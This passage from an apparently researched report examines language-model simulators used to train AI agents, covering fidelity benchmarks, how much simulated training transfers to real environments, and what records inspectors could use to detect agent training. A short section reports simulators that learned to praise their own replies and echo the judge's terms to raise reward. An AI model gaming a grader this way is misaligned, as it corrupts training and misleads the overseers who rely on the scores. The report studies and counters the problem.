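The Qwen team built AgentWorldBench to test its own simulator. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the team ran five strong agents on nine established sets of tasks in real environments and recorded every action and the environment's reply. It then cut the recordings into 2,170 test cases, which cover all seven kinds of environment that the simulator handles. In each case, the simulator reads the recording up to and including an action, then predicts the environment's reply.

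GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real reply and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The final score is the average of these five, rescaled to be out of 100. Only some of the content has to match exactly. If the agent prints a file it has just written, the prediction must be identical to the file's text. But if the system assigns a process the number 18204, a simulator that writes 42731 loses no points, because nobody could have predicted the number.

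The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model narrowly led with an average of 58.71, which is a grade rather than the percentage of replies that were correct. The best score by any model was about 70 for tool servers and desktops, 68.49 for software projects, 54.66 for websites and only 37.82 for search. A simulator can often use the code and the history to work out what a program will print, but not what a web page contains.

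Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities with each of the three judge models. Long and colleagues later tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on the website cases. It scored 92.8 for format and 37.6 for factual accuracy, so simulated pages can look real even when their contents are inaccurate.

Qwen-AgentWorld's narrow lead deserves some caution because its reinforcement learning rewarded the same five qualities that the benchmark measures. Another reason for caution is that, in one of the team's experiments, reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone raised a model's score for search from 20.2 to 32.0. Terminal sessions contain few facts about the web, so much of the gain probably came from writing replies in a form that the judge scores highly. The team concludes instead that the model had learned how environments respond to actions in general.

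### Simulators that praised their own output

Besides adding praise to its replies, the simulator learned to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised its reward without making the replies more accurate.

In addition to the program checks and stricter judging, the Qwen team had the training software remove the simulator's reasoning, which could also contain praise, and pass only the predicted reply to the judge.

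These changes don't solve the problem when the real reply is unpredictable, as with most search results. The judge can then assess only whether a reply is plausible and complete, so a simulator can still learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more accurate. This is hard to detect from the scores, which also rise when accuracy improves. Testing agents in real environments avoids the problem because the replies there don't come from a simulator trained to satisfy a judge.

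### Losing track of what an action changed

AgentWorldBench evaluates only the simulator's reply. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) also tested whether simulators correctly track the environment's underlying state, using programs instead of a judge. They started from environments that EnvScaler had generated as working code. An agent used the tools in these environments, and the software recorded the complete state before and after each call. The researchers selected 400 test cases in 167 environments from these recordings.

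The simulator receives the full state, the tool call and the tool's source code. It must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state, and a program checks both for an exact match. The table shows how seven leading models did, with GPT-5.4 as an example. The last three columns are percentages.

| Changes to the state | Test cases | GPT-5.4, reply correct | GPT-5.4, state correct | All seven models, state correct |
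|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 1 | 25 | 84 | 60 | 36–72 |
| 2 | 25 | 76 | 20 | 8–28 |
| 3 | 50 | 82 | 36 | 24–36 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 24 | 6–30 |
| 5 | 50 | 74 | 2 | 0–4 |
| 6 | 50 | 74 | 8 | 0–8 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 74 | 26 | 4–28 |

The models were nearly always right about calls that should change nothing, but almost never right about calls that should make five changes. The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive operations, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, which need only one rule applied ten times. The difficult calls change several unrelated things at once. For example, checking a one-time password changes five fields in three records.

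Some of these failures are unavoidable. If a tool stores the current time, which no model can predict, the exact match fails even when everything else is right. Such values appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures that involve three or more changes, so about three quarters of those failures have some other cause. The models often left out a record that the tool creates as a side effect, such as a log entry.

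The models also relied on expectations about how a tool should behave instead of following its code. In one case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings. One model rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three others rejected ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The tool's code contained neither rule. The airline tools in *τ-bench* pose the same risk because they allow some changes that a sensible airline would block.

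The most worrying errors for training are those the agent cannot see. For four of the seven models, between 50 and 64 percent of the failures with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. The agent reads that its action worked, but the simulator's version of the result is already wrong. This does no harm if nothing later depends on the missing change. Otherwise, the simulator may contradict its earlier reply when the agent checks its work ten steps later, or a judge may score the attempt from a false record.

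Letting the models reason before they answered barely helped. The highest overall share of correct states rose from 42.3 to 43.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 42.0 percent. Fine-tuning helped only with the easier cases. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments. Its overall share of correct states was 45.3 percent, higher than that of any of the seven leading models without reasoning, but its share was only 2 percent for cases with five changes.

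EnvSimBench is easier than simulating an environment for training because it supplies the correct state at every step, so mistakes can't accumulate. It also supplies the tool's code, which Simia's simulator never had. But it is stricter in another way, since a training simulator that makes up a shop's stock has no real database to contradict and only has to follow sensible rules and stay consistent. The benchmark therefore shows where simulators are likely to fail, but not how often those failures spoil an agent's training.

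### Agentic language world models

One remedy is to make the simulator an agent too, which Long and colleagues call an agentic language world model. Their system, Trace2Env (October 2026), described earlier, compiles a reference book from old recordings and keeps a separate record of the current state.

For each action, the simulator can look things up in the reference book, the state record and the earlier exchange. It then proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state. An ordinary program tries out the changes on a copy of the record, checks that they are of a permitted kind and break no known rule, and saves them if they pass. If a check fails, the program discards the changes but keeps the reply, so the agent may read about a change that the record doesn't contain. EnvSimBench found this kind of hidden error.

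Long and colleagues tested the system on whole tasks by having an agent solve each task in simulation and then replaying its actions in the real environment. They used household tasks from ALFWorld and science tasks from SciWorld, and reported success rates in percent.

| Environment and simulator | Agent working in the real environment | Agent working in simulation | Simulated actions replayed for real |
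|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 85 | 92.5 | 45 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 |

When the simulator was given an ordinary prompt, the agent succeeded more often in simulation than in the real environment, and almost none of its ALFWorld solutions worked in the real one. The simulator's acceptance of a wrong verb may explain much of this. In Long and colleagues' example, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box on a table. The real program requires "move", but the prompted simulator reported that the box was on the table. Most ALFWorld tasks involve placing something somewhere, so this error could ruin nearly every solution. Trace2Env had recordings of failed commands and correctly replied that nothing happened. The agent then asked for help and found the right verb.

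When Long and colleagues removed the state record in a test on single terminal replies, the score fell by only about one point out of 65, which could be chance. Examples from the recordings helped more. The record should matter more over long tasks, but they did not test removing it there.

This restores code execution only in part. A program stores and checks the state, so the simulation no longer exists only as text in a transcript, but the agent's commands still don't run. If the agent starts a script, the simulator predicts what the script would print. The software could in principle apply well-supported rules without calling the model, but no rule in the reported experiments met the conditions, so the model had to generate every reply. Terminal-Universe, another 2026 system that Long and colleagues discuss, uses recordings to rebuild terminal workspaces in which commands do run, so it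 can be used to build real sandboxes cheaply.

Trace2Env is also expensive. In the terminal test, each reply took about five model calls and 38 seconds and cost about 19 cents, compared with 4 cents for an ordinary prompt. At 19 cents each, the 64,000 replies in one ZeroSearch run would cost about $12,000. Long and colleagues did not train any agents in Trace2Env, so its effect on training is unknown.

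### How much of the real gain simulation recovers

The most direct test of a simulated environment is to train one agent in it and an identical agent in the real environment, then test both in the real one. A simple measure compares their improvements:

share of gain recovered = (score after simulated training − starting score) / (score after real training − starting score)

In GTM's web search experiment, the agent's score rose from 32.8 to 41.8 after training with simulated search, and from 32.8 to 42.4 after training with the real service. The gain from simulated search was therefore 94 percent of the gain from the real service (9.0 / 9.6).

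Dividing the gain from simulated training by the gain from real training is misleading when the real gain is small. On OfficeBench tasks with three applications, Simia's agent started at 27.3 percent and reached 34.5 percent after training in simulation and 28.6 percent after training in the real environment. The ratio is 7.2 / 1.3, or 554 percent. If the test had 55 tasks, as the percentages suggest, each task is worth 1.8 points. With one fewer success, the agent trained in the real environment would have lost 0.5 points, and the ratio would be about −1,440 percent.

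The table applies the measure to the comparisons for which a starting score is available. GTM's scores are multiplied by 100 where necessary.

| System and test | Start | After simulated training | After real training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch, questions answered with Google (Qwen-2.5-3B base) | 8.82 | 34.47 | 32.81 | 107% |
| GTM, web search | 32.8 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 94% |
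| GTM, document retrieval | 21 | 34, before a collapse | 40 | 68% |
| GTM, programs for Nvidia chips | 0 | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Simia, office work with two applications | 57.8 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 230% |
| Simia, office work with three applications | 27.3 | 34.5 | 28.6 | 554% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, WideSearch | 34.02 | 50.3 | 45.6 | 141% |
| WM-R1, AndroidWorld (7B) | 22.4 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 229% |

Shares above 100 percent do not establish that simulation is better than reality, because something else also differed in each of these cases. ZeroSearch made its results gradually noisier, Simia's simulator gave reasons for failed actions, and the simulated search engine in the WideSearch experiment left answers out of its snippets. WM-R1's agents could preview their actions during the test, and the agent trained on live Android came from a different project. An engineer could have added most of these features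 to real training.

GTM comes closer to changing only the tool, and training in its simulation recovered 63 to 94 percent of the benefit of real training. The document-retrieval figure, however, comes from the simulated run's peak, before the agent's performance collapsed. ZeroSearch's agent recovered 86 percent when a general model with only a prompt wrote the search results, and 99 percent with a fine-tuned simulator and a constant amount of noise. These few experiments suggest that plain simulation captures most of the benefit of real training for search and somewhat less for running code.

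DreamGym's main results do not include scores for untrained agents, so they give only an upper limit on the share of real training's improvement that simulated training achieved on ALFWorld. Simulated training scored below real training in all six ALFWorld comparisons, so the share is largest if the untrained agent scored zero. For Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO, simulated training scored 71.0 and real training scored 79.8, so the share is at most 89 percent. Across the six comparisons, the upper limits range from 86 to 97 percent, and the true shares are lower if the untrained agents could solve any tasks.

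EnvACE is missing because the GRPO agent in its comparison almost certainly also trained with simulated tools. None of the customer-service experiments has a clear comparison with training in a real environment, so the share is unknown for booking systems and accounts. A single call to these systems often changes several records, and EnvSimBench suggests that simulators do worst there.

### How real the real environments are

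The "real" environment in these comparisons is usually a benchmark's sandbox. OfficeBench runs actual office programs and AndroidWorld runs actual apps, but both use test data and a fixed list of tasks. The main exceptions are the search experiments, in which agents used live Google results or the open web. Simulation has also worked best for search, which is reassuring, although search is one of the few tasks that need no lasting state.

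Simia's agents were trained with one simulated customer and tested with another, because a language model plays the customer in *τ²-Bench*. Both are probably more patient and clearer than many real customers, so a good score doesn't show how an agent would handle an angry or confused person.

The training material also often resembles the test, as in Simia's airline and shop conversations and some of WM-R1's phone tasks. This is reasonable for a developer who wants an agent for one particular job, but it gives less reason to expect the agent to improve generally.

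Finally, most of the agents are small and started from low scores. Larger agents may have less to gain, as the WideSearch results suggest.

### A later test of Simia's agent

The clearest sign that narrow training can make a model worse comes from the EnvACE comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which Simia's agent scored 19.78 on the Berkeley function calling test, compared with 44.04 for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

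| Test | Qwen3-8B | Simia's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, calls to the test makers' own functions | 88.09 | 32.46 |
| Berkeley, calls to functions contributed by users | 80.90 | 44.30 |
| Berkeley, several turns | 42.09 | 1.47 |
| Berkeley, memory | 22.15 | 5.65 |
| Berkeley, web search | 10.63 | 9.38 |
| Berkeley, recognising that no function fits | 79.58 | 86.54 |
| *τ²-Bench*, shop | 41.2 | 49.3 |
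| *τ²-Bench*, airline | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| *τ²-Bench*, telecom | 20.8 | 15.1 |

One possible explanation is that the agent writes its tool calls in the style it learned in Simia, which the Berkeley grader may not be able to read. It would then fail any task that needs a call but still pass those where the right answer is to make none. The results roughly fit this, since the only Berkeley score that rose was for recognising that no function fits. On FinMCP-Bench, a test of financial tools, the agent also made only 11 percent of the expected calls, compared with 43 percent for Qwen3-8B.

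Format can't be the whole explanation, however. The agent got between a third and a half of the simpler Berkeley calls right, so the grader could read many of them. It also did well on the shop and airline parts of *τ²-Bench*, averaging 50.2, about what Li and colleagues had measured, so it evidently ran properly there. Yet it scored lower than the untrained model on the telecom part, which Simia had not simulated.

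This suggests that the training also weakened some general skills, which can happen when a model is fine-tuned intensively on a narrow set of examples. Counting the calls that the Berkeley grader rejected as unreadable would show how much each cause contributed, but the published scores don't include that count. We also can't tell from the comparison whether simulation was responsible, because training on the same number of real airline conversations might have had the same effect. EnvACE's 8-billion-parameter agent, which learned from a much wider range of simulated tools, improved slightly on the Berkeley test.

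### Perfect previews and computer-use agents

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs. At each step the agent proposed three actions, and a judge, the same model with a different prompt, chose one. In some runs the judge also saw a preview of each action's result.

Some previews were a language model's description of the expected result. For the others, the researchers saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out the action, took a screenshot and restored the machine. The screenshot showed the judge the action's real result, apart from rare differences such as a changed advertisement, so no learned world model could have given a more accurate preview.

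The agents also had tutorials, either found online and checked by a person or written by Gemini 3.8 Flash for the particular task. The table shows the percentage of 360 desktop tasks that one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, completed within 50 steps.

| What the judge saw | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| True screenshots, one step ahead | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| True screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6 | 57.7 |
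| True screenshots, three steps ahead | not reported | 58.0 |

Tutorials raised scores by ten points, and adding perfect previews to them made almost no further difference. Without tutorials, seeing two steps ahead raised scores by about three points, or about four when the limit was 15 steps. Written predictions were less useful. Combined with tutorials, they gave scores of 51.5 to 54.0, lower than tutorials alone.

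Attempts still failed when the judge could see the true future. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 of these failures. Most often, the agent or the judge thought the task was complete when it was not. The next most common problem was that the judge did not recognise which action made progress, so it might choose the same failing action again.

The study tested planning with previews during a task and did not update the agents' weights, so it is not evidence against training in simulation. It was also limited to three models from one family and to judges with no special training in using previews.

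Many simulated environments rely on a language model to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and its mistakes could affect training. If that model cannot recognise a finished task from an accurate screenshot, making the simulated screens more accurate won't correct the reward. A reference solution, such as the one WM-R1 gives its judge, makes the decision easier.

### Does higher fidelity lead to better transfer?

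Some experiments suggest that more faithful simulators train better agents. ZeroSearch's agents scored higher when they trained against larger simulators. In the OpenClaw experiment, Qwen-AgentWorld, which averaged 58.71 on AgentWorldBench, trained a clearly better agent than Qwen3.6-Plus, which averaged 50.81. But the ZeroSearch simulators have no comparable fidelity scores, and the two simulators in the OpenClaw experiment are too few to establish a trend.

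Other results show that more accurate simulation does not always produce better transfer. Language models simulate search less accurately than any other environment, yet simulated search has produced some of the best transfer. The WideSearch agents trained on invented facts, which could not match any real search result. In DreamGym, simulated training came closer to matching real training on WebShop than on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld is easier to simulate accurately.

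A simulator's average score also doesn't account for what is in its prompt. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a simulator with the same weights trained a much better tool-server agent when its prompt contained detailed instructions about each environment. On the tool-server part of AgentWorldBench, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 68.24, no better than the general model it started from, which scored 68.31.

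A better predictor of transfer would probably be whether the simulator correctly reproduces whatever determines what the agent should do next. When ZeroSearch's simulator named the wrong winner of the Tour de France, an agent could still practise searching for the runner-up. When the prompted ALFWorld simulator accepted "put" instead of "move", only one short reply was wrong, but an agent rewarded for that attempt would learn a command that never works in the real environment. A fidelity score averaged over all replies gives these two errors similar weight. To measure the difference, researchers would have to train the same agent in several simulators, each with a known kind of error, and test every version in the real environment.

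## Evidence left behind when no sandbox runs

When a model writes the replies to an agent's tool calls, no outside software has to run, so an inspector loses the most visible sign that a developer is training an agent. Such training leaves no container or network footprint only in the narrow sense that no container carries out the agent's commands and no traffic reaches a tool server. It still produces tool calls, replies, scores and new weights, and most of the published systems also needed a second model, an outside service or an earlier period of real interaction.

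### What training in real sandboxes leaves

A sandbox starts from an image, a stored package of an operating system, tools and the files for a task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a service that creates sandboxes for reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data production. Its images combine common layers, such as the operating system, with the source code and programs that a particular task needs. Fetching these images from a registry, the server that stores them, takes time, bandwidth and disk space. An inspector could therefore look for the image library. For a coding agent, it would presumably contain many code repositories, each prepared as a task.

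Each Beam sandbox is a pod, the unit Kubernetes uses to schedule containers on machines. When the training software requests a sandbox, the response identifies the sandbox and the cluster that runs it, and later commands go directly to that cluster. Each attempt therefore produces a request to create a sandbox, then a series of commands, then a request to delete it. Beam draws its capacity from several locations and providers, so some of this traffic probably travels between data centres. Any system that handles the traffic could log it, although developers rarely publish how long they keep such logs.

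Large developers run far more sandboxes than a research group would need. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's sandbox platform, a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and the requests come in bursts. If every sandbox needed one processor core, they would fill 250 servers with 128 cores each. The actual number of servers may be much lower, because a sandbox does little while the agent is thinking, so several can share a core.

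DeepSeek's platform may also interrupt a half-finished attempt and resume it later, for example after an update to the policy, so it must preserve the state of the sandbox. The rewards come from signals that only execution produces, such as test results, printed output and exit codes (the numbers that programs return to report success or failure). If the image and the commands still exist, an inspector can in principle check a developer's account by running them again and comparing the results.

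Other companies may hold some of the evidence. *Sandman* (2026), which describes another sandbox service, lists E2B, Modal and Daytona among the platforms where customers can create sandboxes and run code in them. Such a supplier presumably keeps records of each customer's account, usage and payments. Even the small real-environment baseline in the DreamGym experiments would have left such records, because Chen and colleagues ran its four web servers on Amazon's cloud.

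However, a fleet of sandboxes does not prove that a developer is training an agent. Beam uses the same service for training and evaluation, so an inspector would also have to connect the sandboxes to changes in a model's weights.

The absence of containers is even weaker evidence that no sandbox ran, because code can run without them. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a container-free system for training coding agents. Each update used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, and each of the 128 attempts actually ran code in its own isolated environment. One pass through 1,600 tasks therefore took 100 updates and 12,800 attempts. Even training in real sandboxes leaves a small physical footprint at this scale, since a single server with 32 processor cores and a two-terabyte disk was enough for the version with containers.

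### The footprint case by case

The table compares the main arrangements. Entries marked "inferred" are conclusions from how each system works.

| Training | Do the agent's actions execute? | Does traffic leave the cluster? | Is there a second model? | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sandbox service | Yes | Often, to other sites or suppliers (inferred) | Not required | Images, scheduling requests, saved states, command output, test results |
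| SWE-MiniSandbox | Yes, without containers | Not required (inferred) | Not required | Code repositories, command output, test results |
| Simia | No | Yes, to o4-mini (inferred) | o4-mini, as simulator and judge | Recorded conversations, transcripts, the provider's usage records (inferred) |
| DreamGym, simulated phase | No | Not required (inferred) | A simulator with 8 billion parameters | Recorded real attempts, simulator weights, stored transitions, invented tasks |
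| EnvACE | No | Not required (inferred) | A judge with 30 billion parameters | Tool descriptions, transcripts, checklists, scores |
| Training with a downloaded Qwen-AgentWorld | No | Only for the download (inferred) | A simulator with 35 billion parameters, and usually a judge | Simulator weights, environment descriptions, transcripts, grading criteria (inferred) |
| Next-state training | No, but short programs check some predictions | Not required (inferred) | A judge | Recordings of real environments, predictions, scores |

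Simia has the clearest network footprint of the simulated systems. Li and colleagues trained the agent on eight Nvidia A100 chips, while o4-mini wrote every reply and set the reward. OpenAI hosts o4-mini, so the requests to it must have left the training machine. With 16 attempts at a task and up to 40 rounds in each, one task could produce up to 640 requests for replies and another 16 for rewards in a single training step. Training ran for 64 steps.

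Each request for a reply included everything the agent had done so far, so the provider received a nearly full transcript of the agent's training. If the provider kept its logs, it could probably recognise the activity from the text alone. The logs would be independent evidence only if the provider and the developer were different companies. If a company trained agents against its own hosted model, the same requests would be internal traffic.

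DreamGym's simulator is small enough to run next to the agent, so nothing has to leave the cluster. Requests still pass between the two models, and the simulator may run in a container. Qwen, for example, provides commands for serving its published simulator from a container at a local address. Containers and network traffic can therefore be present even when none of the agent's actions execute. An inspector would need to know what the container runs and what the messages contain to distinguish this setup from a real sandbox.

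### EnvACE: up to 902,400 turns without a tool server

In EnvACE, the policy writes the tools' replies as well as the calls, which removes the separate simulator too. Xu and colleagues used 16 tasks per training step with four attempts at each, which makes 64 attempts, and trained for 470 steps. Each attempt could last up to 30 turns. The maximum length of the run is therefore:

64 attempts × 470 steps × 30 turns = 902,400 turns

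The actual number was probably much lower, because an attempt ends when the agent gives its final answer. If attempts averaged ten turns, for example, the total would be 300,800. The run sampled 7,520 tasks, slightly fewer than the 8,000 dialogues CM2 had prepared, so it may have used each task only once.

If the agent had instead called working tools, once per turn, the software would have had to prepare or reset an environment 30,080 times, once for each attempt. It would have received and answered up to about 900,000 calls, and could have logged the time, arguments and result of each. It might also have checked the environment's final state after each attempt.

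The hardware for this would have been modest, because each training step uses only 64 attempts. One server handled twice as many coding environments in the SWE-MiniSandbox comparison, and a tool that looks up a booking needs less computing power than a software test. The loss of the log is more serious for an inspector. A tool server keeps its own record of what the agent did, which the inspector can compare with the developer's. In EnvACE, the training software holds both sides of the exchange, so the inspector has no separate server log to compare.

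That software must keep the text of every call and every rehearsed reply until it has updated the policy. It also needs the reward for each attempt and, because EnvACE calculates a separate baseline for each role, a label showing whether the policy wrote each output as the agent or as the environment. These labels would be strong evidence that a model had replaced the tools. The judge is a separate model, so it must also receive the transcripts, or parts of them, for scoring.

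The method doesn't require developers to keep these records after the update, but keeping them would take little storage. Xu and colleagues limited the input to 12,000 tokens and each response to 8,000. If a complete transcript fits within those two limits, all 30,080 transcripts contain at most about 600 million tokens, or roughly 2.4 gigabytes of plain text. An inspection regime could reasonably require developers to retain that much.

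Saved transcripts are less trustworthy than a log from an independent system, but an inspector could test them. The training algorithm uses the probability that the policy gave to each token when it generated the text. With the transcripts and a copy of the policy saved at the same point in training, an inspector could recalculate these probabilities and check whether they match the ones used in training. This is an inference from the algorithm, and no one has tried it in an experiment with EnvACE.

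Some working software did run during testing. Xu and colleagues report scores on *τ²-Bench*, whose tools execute, for several versions of the policy from step 50 to step 470. They must therefore have saved copies of the policy during training and connected them to real tools. Those connections would be evidence that someone had tested an agent, but not of how the agent had learned.

### Records that stay with the developer

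Simulated training needs a description of the tools, because neither the agent nor the simulator can learn about them through use. For example, the rehearsal prompt that Xu and colleagues published lists the permitted tools and instructs the model to act as a silent function executor. If an inspector found such a prompt in a developer's training code, it would be almost conclusive evidence that a model was simulating tools.

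The transcripts are harder to interpret because the training examples for an ordinary chatbot that looks up the weather also contain tool calls and replies. Long attempts, a single score for the whole task and a model update based on that score would together point much more clearly to agent training. An inspector would have to see how the files fit together, since none is conclusive alone.

Grading criteria for a simulated environment may reveal more than those for a real sandbox. A program that compares two databases can be hard to understand without knowing the task. In a simulation there is no final database to compare, so the criteria often have to describe success in words. In the tool-server experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator's instructions specify the final state the agent should bring about. An inspector could read such instructions to learn whether the developer was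 training a model to answer questions or to carry out work.

A specialised simulator is also evidence, although it has other uses, such as testing agents or helping them plan. Its absence means little, because ZeroSearch and TRUSTEE showed that an ordinary language model can simulate tools well enough to train a weak agent, and nearly every AI developer has such a model. When a developer uses an ordinary model as the simulator, the evidence is in the prompts and transcripts.

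Simulation moves some of the work from ordinary processors to AI chips. If each of EnvACE's rehearsed replies were 300 tokens long, the maximum of 902,400 replies would total about 270 million tokens. The policy generates these replies and then trains on them. A real tool's replies would come from outside the policy, and the training update would normally exclude them. The judge adds more computation. But chips perform the same kinds of operation in other language-model training, so it is unclear whether outside measurements could distinguish this work.

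Finally, developers have a strong reason to test their agents on real software, since simulated scores can be badly wrong. The Qwen team tested its next-state-trained model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with eight processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a three-hour time limit, and averaged the scores over five runs. It also ran the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified three times, so one version of the model needed 1,500 attempts, all of which involved running code. SWE-MiniSandbox trained its agents without containers but tested them in the benchmark's official ones.

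An inspector should therefore expect to find some sandboxes at almost any company that develops agents, but finding them would not show how the company trains those agents. If the company had a very capable agent and only enough sandbox records to account for testing, the inspector would have good reason to ask whether it trained the agent in simulation, trained it to imitate recorded examples, or obtained the model elsewhere.

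### The real interactions behind a simulator

Collecting a simulator's training data from real environments leaves a sandbox footprint too. Qwen-AgentWorld's was very large, because most of its data came from real systems that the Qwen team ran continuously. The recordings in its reinforcement-learning data average 13.4 turns. If that average holds for all 10 million trajectories, the simulator learned from about 134 million turns, nearly 150 times the maximum number in EnvACE's training.

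Some of those actions probably left traces on other people's systems. When the team cleaned its recordings of phones, websites and desktops, it removed those that contained web errors or CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to block automated visitors. This suggests that some of the browsers visited live sites, whose operators could have logged the visits.

DreamGym's simulators needed only 13,600 recorded attempts in total, some of them from other groups. The WebArena recordings, for example, included attempts by leaderboard agents such as IBM's CUGA, which may have run on machines unconnected to Meta or its partner universities.

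The use of real software can therefore happen long before the agent's training, and in a different place. An inspector who visited only during the simulated phase might see AI chips and stored recordings, but no phones or browsers. The recordings would then be the best remaining evidence. They would show which kinds of software the simulator had learned to imitate, and so which skills the developer might be teaching the agent.

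EnvACE left almost no earlier evidence of this kind, because a language model wrote its training dialogues. The policy's knowledge of how tools behave must have come mostly from those dialogues and from Qwen3-8B's original training. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-8B partly on real agent records, but that would have been before Xu and colleagues began their work. Not every simulated training run, then, has a large sandbox operation behind it.

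### A simulator downloaded from another organisation

This problem is hardest when one organisation builds a simulator and another downloads it. Anyone can download the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld, but the 397-billion-parameter version does not appear to be public. The larger model was the simulator in the OpenClaw and tool-server experiments, which provide much of the evidence that agents can learn from Qwen-AgentWorld. The smaller model scores only slightly lower on the team's test of simulated replies (56.39 against 58.71), so it may well be useful for training too, but those experiments do not establish this.

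The published weights take up about 70 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter. One of Qwen's example commands divides the model across four chips. After the download, the simulator can answer an agent's calls without contacting Alibaba or anyone else. The developer would never have had a fleet of phones, browsers or terminals. The records of the real interactions would belong to Alibaba and might be in a country where the inspector has no authority.

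Even complete access to Alibaba's records would not reveal what a particular user did with the simulator. The recordings show how Alibaba built it, but any number of developers could later use the same weights. The site that hosts the weights may have records of which accounts or addresses downloaded them, but organisations can also pass copies to each other. The site's page for the model lists 223 downloads in a month, any of which might have been for research, testing or curiosity.

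The useful evidence is therefore at the developer's site, where an inspector could look for the simulator's weights and the software that serves them. The agent's transcripts should also contain replies that the simulator generated, and an inspector could give the public model the same prompts and check whether it assigns those replies a high probability. This test would work less well if the developer had trained the simulator further on its own data, but that training would also have produced records.

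To train a competent agent with a downloaded simulator, a developer also needs detailed descriptions of the environments. The Qwen team based its descriptions for the OpenClaw and tool-server experiments on real trajectories, and another developer who did the same would leave a small amount of evidence from real environments. The developer could avoid this by inventing the descriptions, as the Qwen team did for its fictional search worlds, but the invented databases and questions would then be part of the record.

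Export controls and licences for AI chips would not cover this transfer, because the simulator is a file. If an agreement treated real agent environments as a controlled resource, its drafters would have to decide whether it also covered a model trained on millions of recordings from them. A simulator is a poor substitute for some kinds of software, but anyone who has its weights has part of what the original machines produced.

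### Next-state training looks like question answering

Training a model to predict what an environment returns is even harder to classify. In the Qwen team's experiment, this training improved an agent even though each example was a single prediction with no tool calls.

Here, the prompt already contains the agent's actions and the model writes the environment's reply, whereas in ordinary agent training the model writes the actions. An inspector who searched the model's outputs for tool calls would therefore find few or none, even though the prompts contain many. The Qwen team also removes the original agent's reasoning from its recordings, leaving only the agent's actions and the environment's replies.

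The workload is also different. A prompt may contain up to 128,000 tokens of history, while the predicted reply is usually a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long. The Qwen team takes only one prediction from each recording, because training became unstable when several examples shared the same beginning. In the logs, this would look much like training a model to answer questions about long documents, although the team does not make that comparison.

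A few traces of software environments remain. The prompts describe a terminal, a phone or a set of tools, and the scores depend on how well the prediction matches a recorded reply. For some examples, a short program checks the answer, but it never carries out the agent's action. The Qwen team took the recordings for this stage from trajectories it had accumulated internally.

None of this would show that the developer intended to improve an agent. The Qwen team used the same kind of training to build its simulator, and a developer could truthfully say that was its purpose too. The starting model may provide better evidence, because it had almost certainly learned to act as an agent earlier. An inspector who examined only the prediction stage would miss that earlier training. Testing the model before and after the prediction stage would show an agent improving during a run that contained no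 agent tasks.

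## What network, power and workload checks would detect

Most of the evidence described so far is in a developer's own files, which an outside inspector may never receive. Researchers have therefore proposed checks that depend less on the developer's cooperation, such as recording network traffic, metering power and re-running a sample of the work. Most of these checks can show that someone is training a model, or that a data centre is doing undeclared work, but not what the model is learning to do.

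That limitation matters little for a rule that caps the amount of training, but a great deal for a rule like Aguirre's, which would permit a capable question-answering model and forbid a highly autonomous general agent. In Baker and colleagues' breakdown of verification, a verifier has to confirm that the operator produced its declared models as it claims, test whether those models, their data and their code comply with the rule, and rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and hidden data centres. Whether a run trained an agent depends on the data and code, so it is part of the compliance test. Power and current measurements mainly help find undeclared work.

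### Recording traffic at the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for every data link between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic, which are short strings that change if the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes and their times, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

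A random sample is enough. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. They leave others to work out how to replay the declared work and how to decide whether it was allowed.

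How much of an agent's training the device would record depends on where the replies come from. If the agent practises on live websites or in a supplier's sandboxes, every call and reply crosses the boundary, and the operator cannot alter the record afterwards. Simia's requests to o4-mini would also cross it, and a few challenges could produce nearly complete transcripts. EnvACE's rehearsed replies and DreamGym's simulated pages would never cross it, so the device would record only what came in beforehand, such as the starting model, the recorded dialogues or a downloaded simulator. The device would also miss calls to real sandboxes in the same data centre, so simulation removes this evidence only where the developer would otherwise have used outside services.

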